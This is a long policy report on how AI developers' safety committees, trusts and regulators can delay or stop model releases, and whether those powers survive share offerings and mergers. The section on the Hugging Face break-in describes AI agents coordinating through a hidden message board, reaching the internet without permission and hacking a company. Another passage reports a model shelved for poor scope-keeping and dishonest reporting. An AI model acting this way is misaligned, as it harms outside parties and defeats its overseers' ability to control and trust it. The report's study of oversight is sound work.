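The assessment mostly covers what the model tells its users. A technical document issued in 2024, which became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks. The first group concerns breaches of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, without refusing too many harmless ones.

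These tests are much more definite than anything in the American laws, so an official can refuse a model without inventing a standard. But they would be a poor way to settle the tester's dispute, because a model could give acceptable answers to 950 of the 1,000 questions and still help a skilled user break into a hospital's network. The measures also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they do not cover training runs or internal use.

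The registration process identifies the company that offers the service and a person responsible for the algorithm's security. This gives officials someone to hold to account, but that person doesn't have to be independent of the owner or able to veto the owner's decisions. The measures also don't require officials to assess whether the controlling shareholder is fit to run an AI company, as British regulators do for banks. At DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng can still decide when a model is ready, as long as the public service passes. The state can also influence him in ways that don't depend on the registration rules, including through its AI fund's vote at DeepSeek.

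### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Each company must also bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee must receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

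The accord goes further than the state laws in one respect, because it names a body that must oversee safety. Since the committee has to make sure problems are fixed, it could reasonably demand that the company fix the tester's problem before the release. But the accord doesn't give the committee a veto or require the company to wait for its decision. It also lets the company decide who counts as independent.

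The accord also does not settle which company in a group should have the committee. For xAI it would presumably be SpaceX, where Musk chooses most of the directors. OpenAI could offer its Safety and Security Committee, but that committee belongs to the Foundation, and it may not count as independent because the two boards overlap.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump described its approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which carries a legal risk because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. A statute could impose the same delay on every company without requiring competitors to agree on it.

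If a company wrote the accord's board committee and auditor into its SB 53 framework, California could penalize it for breaking those promises, but companies can choose to leave them out.

The two executive orders that Trump signed on the same day dealt with the government's terminology and its website. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. In June, the month it used export controls against Anthropic's models, the administration had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

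Congress may replace the state laws. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the House bill, which would license outside assessors, would also move the frontier safety rules of all three states to the federal level. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that another sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

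Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent assessors, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That change would help the tester, who objects only that a safeguard needs another month. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to be able to shut down their systems. Halting a system over the owner's objection would require both that ability and someone with the authority to use it.

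The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, a company's promise to let a committee review its models could become voluntary again.

### What a licence would add

New York would probably need the fewest changes to create a licence like those for banks and nuclear plants. It already forbids large developers to operate without a filing, and it puts a financial regulator in charge. The legislature would have to let the regulator reject a filing, set conditions on who makes safety decisions, and stop a company that broke them. The legislature could also write similar conditions for the owner, although a large developer might challenge them in court or threaten to leave the state.

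The table is current as of early December 2026. The last column assumes a licence that requires an independent safety committee, forbids a release while the committee has an unresolved objection, and prevents the company from changing these rules without the regulator's consent.

| Regime and status | What it requires about safety decisions | Can an official stop a release? | What a licence would add |
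|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers internal governance; the company chooses who decides | No | A required decision-maker, and state consent before the company changes its rules |
| New York, RAISE Act: in force from January 2027 | The same kind of framework, described in detail; a filing that lists some owners | No, except that a company must have a current filing | Power to reject a filing and to set conditions for the owner |
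| Illinois, SB 315: in force from January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | A framework and a yearly independent audit | No | Power to act on a bad audit before the next release |
| European Union, AI Act and Code: Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter assign separate roles for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Yes, but the Commission does not approve models in advance | Approval before release, and a veto for the overseeing committee |
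| China, generative AI measures: in force since August 2023 | A named person responsible for algorithm security; no required independence from the owner | Yes, for services offered to the public in China | Tests of the owner and of who decides, and coverage of internal use |
| United States, White House accord: signed September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | No, though the government has used export controls to suspend models | Legal force, a definition of independence, and a veto for the committee |

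## Whether independent safety bodies have used their powers

None of the American AI safety laws lets an official stop the tester's model, so her best hope is still the companies' own directors, trustees and committee members. They formally have enough power to help her, but it is unclear whether they would use it when a month's delay costs the company a lot of money.

The best evidence that a safety body has used its powers independently would be a documented refusal, delay or dismissal that executives or investors opposed. It also matters whether the decision lasted. Approving what the chief executive already wanted, or delaying a model nobody was in a hurry to sell, doesn't show how a committee would act in a dispute. If a committee has never refused a model, its record is harder to interpret, because the committee may be timid or executives may fix their models beforehand to avoid a refusal.

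### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. This is the clearest case of overseers at a leading AI developer acting against both the chief executive and the investors.

The OpenAI board's legal right to fire Sam Altman was not seriously in doubt. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but could not vote on who ran it. But it could offer jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and it did. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman.

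If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with few employees left. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. On this account, the case shows how hard it is for directors to make a dismissal last, but it is not an example of directors acting against an unsafe model.

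The distinction is less clear than the summary suggests, because some of the distrust concerned safety reviews. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told the directors that a joint safety board, run by OpenAI and Microsoft, had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release without the joint board's required approval, and that the directors had learned of the test from an employee in a hallway.

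More details emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman went to trial. Toner said in a deposition that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors also criticised Altman's honesty. Piedmont Exedra reports that the jury heard in one day from a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofits, who each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Musk had an interest in presenting such witnesses, but they testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them.

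In 2023, the directors used their most disruptive power, dismissal. That threatened every employee's shares and gave almost all employees a reason to resist. Delaying one model by a month would give far fewer of them a reason to leave, so a committee may find it easier to win a series of small disputes than one large one.

### The delays at OpenAI

The best evidence that a safety committee has delayed models is Zico Kolter's testimony in the same trial. He said that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had delayed models twice by formal request and at other times by asking for data. He also said that the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

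Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the delays happened, since he was under oath, although he had some reason to make the committee sound active because Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. It is weaker evidence that the committee would win a serious dispute. The executives may have wanted to release the models and given way because they respected the committee. They may also have already agreed with it, or the delays may have been too short to argue about. Kolter's quoted answers do not cover which models were delayed, for how long, or what the committee was worried about.

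Nothing public connects the committee to OpenAI's July 2025 delay of a model whose weights it planned to publish, though he may have had that delay in mind. Altman announced it as the company's own decision. He said then that he did not know how long the extra work would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, said "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that the company could not withdraw the model later. OpenAI published the weights in August.

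Kolter was also describing the committee's work before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's problems became much more serious.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left a fuller public record of warnings and decisions than any other case. It also tested whether someone would stop a dangerous activity when they had little to lose by stopping it. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so by stopping its hacking tests the company would have lost some computing and research time but no sales.

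The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report and the company's accompanying post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Warning or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how much this mattered |
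| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | A shared software server failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | The security team took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Hacking tests resumed |
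| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI did not yet connect it with its own tests |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection and told Hugging Face |

When the 27 June warning was issued, responders had already found that the agents were using the message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the server failure a week later did not know the board existed, so they approved repairs to a server without knowing that the agents had been using it to cooperate. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

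On-call staff made the first important decision. OpenAI has not said publicly who approved the restart on 7 July. It has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can stop an activity and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that these rights were unclear before.

The SSC's role first appears in the public record on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would oversee its review. The technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through OpenAI's usual safety governance and describes the committee's role in general terms. It does not cover what the committee knew in May, June or early July, or whether it asked for any of the changes that followed.

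The missing facts matter because they would show what kind of failure this was. If nobody told the committee about the agents, its right to information failed, and a stronger veto would not have helped. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it chose not to use its power to stop them. It might instead have demanded repairs that proved inadequate, which would be a more forgivable mistake.

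The outside investigation could not settle this either. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the May observations and the 27 June decision. METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticises the company's own report for containing essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

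Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for more information. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the company's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Casar told OpenAI that its answers were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he requested. Some redactions may be justified because a full account of the attack could help someone repeat it, but that reason does not obviously apply to the name of the committee or manager who approved a restart.

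Critics have suggested that OpenAI's internal oversight was already weakening. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the company dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the break-in, and *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before it. Neither change proves that a better-staffed OpenAI would have stopped the tests. Some people at the company saw the warnings, but no rule required them to act.

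Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff on call are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They would therefore need a reason to let tests continue, whereas on 27 June they let them continue because they saw no need to stop them. This is an improvement, though it gives the decision to employees, and OpenAI has not explained publicly when employees must tell the SSC.

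### Who paused the training

After the break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. On 7 August it said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

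On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and the hold on the company's largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in late September.

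These pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up money and time for safety. They are poor evidence about independent oversight, because OpenAI did not say who ordered them. Its August statement uses "we" throughout and mentions no committee. Altman or his delegate normally makes such decisions, so one of them probably ordered the pauses. In Astra's case the written rule seems to have helped, because OpenAI had agreed in advance to slow down if a test produced the kind of result it did.

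The same uncertainty surrounds GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved at the end of September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and reporting honestly on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that training a model to stay within its authority may also make it give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models but did not stay within its authority well enough.

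OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was probably expensive. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI announced it the day before its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He rejects the theory that it was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but finds it very worrying that a private company made it at all.

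If the decision was unilateral, it shows that executives can be careful without an outside veto, but it may not have been. The SSC could have halted the release, and Jain's team may have withdrawn a model that it expected the committee to refuse. Paul Christiano had joined the SSC less than three weeks earlier, and according to Stokel-Walker he also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The executives were also facing investigations in Congress and California that month, and an outsider has no good way to tell which of these reasons to be careful mattered.

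### Anthropic's trust

Less is publicly known about how Anthropic's trustees have used their powers, partly because their main power is to choose directors, not to rule on models. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". Outsiders have had difficulty following the results.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. Press reports in 2024 gave an earlier date, saying the trust would be able to choose three of the five directors by November of that year. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not specifying the milestones or publishing the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check whether the transfer of power was on schedule.

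The trust's appointees seem to have become a majority of Anthropic's board in spring 2026. *The Trust*, a blog post, dates this to six weeks before the company filed for its share offering in June. The post is unsigned and therefore a weak source, but its date fits with the trust's appointment of Vas Narasimhan in April. Anthropic therefore met its four-year promise more than a year early. If the earlier press reports were right, however, the trustees could have chosen a majority long before they did. They may have wanted time to find good candidates, but a tester could get no help from those directors until they were appointed.

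The timing also matters for two decisions that people might otherwise treat as tests of the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable defence of the change is that competitors might not stop too. But the old promise would have mattered most in a close race, when stopping is expensive, and the new policy exempts that situation.

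If Anthropic followed its 2025 policy, the board consulted the trustees before approving the change, so they had a chance to object. There is no public sign that any trustee objected or that any director voted against the change. The trustees may have argued for changes in private, or agreed that the old promise was unrealistic. *The Trust* indicates that the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority, so the board might have approved the change even if the trustees had objected.

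In April, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that it gave access to about 40 organisations, which could use the model only for defensive computer security work. This restriction presumably cost Anthropic some sales, and it is close to what the tester wanted for her own model. It is unclear whether the trustees asked for it, supported it or only heard about it. Fortune presents the approach as Dario Amodei's. Investors may not have minded much, because Amazon, one of the largest, was among the organisations that got access.

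Both decisions apparently came before the trust's directors had a majority, so neither was a proper test of Anthropic's current board. The trustees have used their power to appoint directors, but they are not known to have removed one, or to have appointed one to change a particular safety decision.

### When the owner decides

Companies where one owner has the final say also delay models. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay when he suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He was therefore using it to argue that companies like his can manage without outside pressure, and he controls nearly all the information about how serious the problem was. If his account is accurate, Meta delayed the model to fix it even though no committee could force it to.

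xAI's record is much worse. In July 2025 its Grok chatbot praised Hitler in public posts on X. The company deleted posts, and it launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. It apologised a few days later and blamed a faulty code update. If anyone at xAI proposed delaying the launch until the company understood what had gone wrong, they did not succeed.

xAI's handling of the sexualised images of early 2026 followed a similar pattern. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. It said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing only after several governments had begun to act. CNN reported that Musk had earlier complained to staff about restrictions on the image tool. A few months later he presented himself in court as a leading advocate for AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony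 vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had been comfortable with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it.

Musk could have ordered xAI to hold back either product, and no investor could have overruled him, but this power did not make a delay likely. Zuckerberg has similar power and apparently used it differently. The results of owner control therefore seem to depend heavily on who the owner is and how much he thinks a scandal will hurt him.

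| Case | Who decided, as far as is known | Outcome | Did an independent body overrule executives or investors? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | He returned after four days | Yes, but the decision did not last | Stokel-Walker |
| OpenAI delays models, before May 2026 | The SSC requested two delays | The models waited | Possibly; Kolter reported no pushback | Not For Private Gain |
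| OpenAI continues and restarts its hacking tests, June and July 2026 | On-call staff in June; not public for the restart in July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No known attempt | OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Not public; probably the executives | Two-week pause; largest run on hold for longer | Not known | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not public; probably the executives | No public release | Not known | CBS News; Jackson |
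| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February 2026 | The board, if it followed the 2025 policy | A weaker promise | No known attempt | Semafor |
| Anthropic limits Mythos, April 2026 | Not clear; Fortune credits Amodei | Access for about 40 organisations | Not known | Fortune |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Presumably Zuckerberg | A delay | No independent body had the power | ETV Bharat |
| xAI launches Grok 4, July 2025, and responds to the image scandal, January 2026 | xAI, under Musk's control | No known delay; limits only after the harm | No independent body had the power | CNN; xAI's public statements |

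### Why so few conclusions are safe

The dismissal of Altman is the only clear case of a documented decision against the wishes of executives and investors, and the official explanation for it was not about safety. The SSC's two requests are the next closest examples. Critics can say that this is very little after three years, though defenders can respond that nobody has yet shown a case in which the committee asked for a delay and the company refused.

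The small number of cases helps the defenders. Trustees with a 50% chance of objecting whenever an objection was justified would stay silent in two such cases 25% of the time. Anthropic's trustees could therefore be fairly willing to act and still have made no public objection to either the policy change or the Mythos release, even if both deserved one. The chance of silence in five such cases would be about 3%, so if that happened, it would be reasonable to conclude that the trustees were much less willing to object than the 50% rate assumes.

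Counting the cases where a safety body stayed silent also requires knowing which ones deserved an objection, and the companies hold most of that evidence. They have much more reason to publicise a delay that makes them look responsible than to reveal that a committee asked for a delay and then gave in, or that an executive withheld a test result from it. A public record based mostly on company announcements will therefore probably overstate how often companies delay voluntarily and understate how often safety bodies lose arguments.

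But companies may also keep successful interventions secret. The public learned of the SSC's two formal requests only because Musk sued and Kolter had to testify. Without that trial, an outsider could easily have concluded that the committee had never delayed anything. Anthropic has faced no comparable trial over its trust, so the two records may differ as much because of what the lawyers happened to ask as because of how the overseers behaved.

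The number of delays is also a poor basis for comparing the companies, because a developer that releases more models has more chances to delay one, and a developer with poor testing may find few reasons to delay. Meta's single announced delay does not show that Zuckerberg is more careful than Anthropic's trustees, and xAI's failures do not show what an independent committee would have done in its place.

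California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could produce better evidence. Because the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant, the state can ask for the SSC's minutes and question its members under oath about what they knew on 27 June.

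## Whether safety powers survive share offerings, mergers and charter changes

Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) refuses to approve the tester's model, and the executives obey. Anyone who still wants the release could try to change the committee itself by rewriting the document that gives it power, merging the company into another one, or dropping the legal form that the power depends on. A company can lawfully do any of these if the right people agree.

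In a Delaware company, the board normally proposes a change to the charter, and the holders of a majority of the votes approve it. If the change would harm one class of shares, that class usually gets a separate vote, but a merger can avoid this requirement. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court held that shareholders with a right to vote on harmful charter changes had no such vote when a merger caused the harm. A charter can preserve the vote by explicitly including mergers. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave a class its vote because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

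A public benefit corporation can also give up that status. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for this, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more.

### What OpenAI needs permission to change

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the Foundation's written approval for changes that would single out and harm the Foundation's OpenAI Class N shares, "including by way of merger or otherwise". OpenAI therefore can't use a merger to avoid the approval requirement for such changes. The table shows what else needs approval and when the Foundation must warn the attorney general.

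| Change | Does the company need the Foundation's approval? | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| The company's mission | Yes | 21 days |
| A sale of the company or its material assets | Yes | 21 days if control changes |
| New shares that can vote in board elections | Yes, with an exception for some Class B shares | 21 days if the charter change materially reduces the Foundation's rights |
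| More OpenAI Class N shares | Yes | None specified |
| Charter or bylaw changes that harm OpenAI's Class N shares | Yes, if they harm those shares disproportionately | 21 days for material charter changes |
| The company's governance guidelines | Yes | None specified |
| The SSC's authority | The committee belongs to the Foundation, whose board can change it | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
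| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not on the approval list | 21 days |

The approvals are weaker than they look, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and could approve a change they had proposed themselves. The notice to the attorney general therefore matters more. The 21 days start only when OpenAI has sent a complete notice. The memorandum doesn't let the attorney general forbid the change, but he could use the time to prepare a lawsuit.

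The 21-day notice period is also shorter than the month the tester asked for. If OpenAI gave notice on the day the committee refused her model, the Foundation could approve the change more than a week before the month ended.

The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but this important safeguard does not clearly appear on either list. The memorandum protects Article III of the charter, which states the mission, but it does not name this rule, which may be in a different article. Deleting the rule would contradict the memorandum, and the Foundation could argue that the deletion harmed its special shares.

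All the approval rights last only while the Foundation holds its OpenAI Class N shares, and its board can give them up. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get 21 days' notice.

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but the yearly limit on removals means they would need about three years to remove the whole board, and the Foundation would choose every replacement. Those shareholders could still remove a director who kept delaying releases.

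New shares would make it easier to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove her. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 15%, her opponents would need about 78% of the other shareholders' votes instead of about 90%, assuming one vote per share. OpenAI can also issue Class B shares to pay for an acquisition without the Foundation's approval. The memorandum treats these as an exception to the rule on shares that vote in board elections, which suggests they carry some vote on directors, presumably on removing them.

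### If OpenAI sells shares to the public

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI was considering a public offering as soon as 2027. Under the memorandum, an offering would not by itself need the Foundation's approval unless the new shares could vote in board elections. The Foundation would still appoint every director, but it would have a smaller stake with which to resist their removal.

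OpenAI might also try to renegotiate before it sells. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that Harvard law professor Jesse Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was lowering the price. OpenAI can end California's memorandum with the attorney general's written consent, without approval from a judge or the legislature. A future attorney general might be willing to bargain to keep OpenAI's headquarters and tax revenue in the state.

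Anthropic's offering has since weakened OpenAI's best argument for a change, because investors paid more than Anthropic first asked despite getting so little control.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of its stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reports that changing the trust's powers required a vote that reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold". Its writer, who got the charter from the state of Delaware, was somewhat reassured to find nothing worse in it but still doubted that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

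Press reports before the 2026 offering put the threshold at 85% of the shareholder vote. That figure came from Anthropic's charter as a private company, which has since been replaced. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve a new structure. Libnanews' *Anthropic* says that the trust's Class T share has its own conditions for amendment under the final prospectus, but does not list them, so it is unclear whether the 85% rule survived.

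Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is the best clue to the new rule. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the few matters on which the employees' Class E shares vote as "specified protections". Together these accounts suggest that Anthropic created the employees' shares partly so that the founders could not weaken the trust on their own.

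If so, the power to remove the trust has moved to insiders, including the executives the trustees are supposed to check. In June, Fried could still describe that power as a "kill switch" held by investors. Since the offering, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they probably can't remove the trust unless the founders agree.

The tester's colleagues might then help decide whether trustees who supported her keep their powers. Employees know more about the models than outside investors do, and some of them probably joined Anthropic because of its caution. But many own shares that would lose value during a long delay, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the staff supported the chief executive.

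The trust's directors may also be an obstacle to weakening it. Under the usual Delaware procedure, the board must propose a charter change before anyone votes on it, and the trust elects four of the seven directors. However, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Zinner wrote the article with a bot, which makes it a weak source, but it supports the earlier report that the board's nominating committee must consent to that seat. If the founders can influence who fills it, that director and the three the founders elect could form a majority to propose weakening the trust.

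A merger should be harder to arrange. Normally the board must approve it, and then the holders of a majority of the votes. A buyer would therefore need the support of at least one director elected by the trust and, in practice, the founders' 50.1%. According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer more difficult.

### When founders disagree or leave

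If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their Class F share, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a new director. If 70% of the Class A votes go to a candidate who wants faster releases, 70% of the Class F votes go to him too, and he wins. A disagreement among the founders can therefore give public shareholders the control that the structure was meant to deny them, provided enough of them vote.

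If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to Libnanews. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders' extra votes would therefore last about 18 months after the group fell below three, and the trust would keep its seats.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, which makes the choice of trustees more important with time. Zinner reports that trustees can renew their one-year terms any number of times, so a group who agreed with one another could stay for decades.

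The trust itself may not last that long. According to KSL, Anthropic's filing provides for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. The charter's public benefit provisions would still apply, but they only require directors to balance the public's interests against investors'. They would not protect the tester from a new holder who chose directors eager to release her model.

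So far the offering has not given suppliers control over the board. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of stock alongside it, but none of that stock carries votes on general matters. The suppliers' contracts may matter more. Zinner reports that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, about 60% of the $117 billion it expected to keep from the share sales. Anthropic would still have to pay these bills if its board delayed an important model, which gives the board less freedom to wait. There is no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to demand a release.

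### How xAI lost its public purpose

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI did not need the consent of independent trustees and made no public announcement, so outsiders learned of the change from state records more than a year later.

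In March 2025, xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. The combined company did not become a benefit corporation again, and in 2026 SpaceX absorbed it. At each step, the laboratory's managers became responsible for a larger business with more goals unrelated to AI safety.

Before these mergers, xAI had also joined other developers in pledging to publish a safety framework, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It released a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August, after launching Grok 4.

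None of these promises bound xAI as a charter or contract would have, so a new owner could replace them after a merger by publishing a different policy. California's SB 53 now gives somewhat better protection, because SpaceX would need a published framework even if it considered xAI's earlier promises void.

xAI is therefore a poor test of whether a strong safeguard can survive a merger. It does show how little benefit corporation status achieves when one person controls the votes and no independent body has to approve a change.

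### Ben & Jerry's and its parent companies

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's provides a better test because its directors had contractual rights. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, they created an independent board at the subsidiary. Its independent members chose their own successors, so Unilever could not fill their seats with allies. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

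The arrangement resembles what DeepMind's founders wanted from Google. It had a weakness, because a single decision can involve both the social mission and finance, as the tester's dispute would.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected to ending the licence. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion in total, according to Gioino. In June 2022, Unilever took the decision away from Ben & Jerry's independent directors by selling the Israeli business to the licensee, who got permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

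Ben & Jerry's sued its parent, Unilever, in federal court in New York. In August 2022, the judge refused to suspend the deal because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm without an order. The two sides settled that December, so no court decided whether Unilever had broken the contract, and by then the licensee already had the business. An independent AI safety committee whose main remedy was a lawsuit could face the same difficulty, although it could argue more convincingly that releasing a dangerous model would cause irreparable harm.

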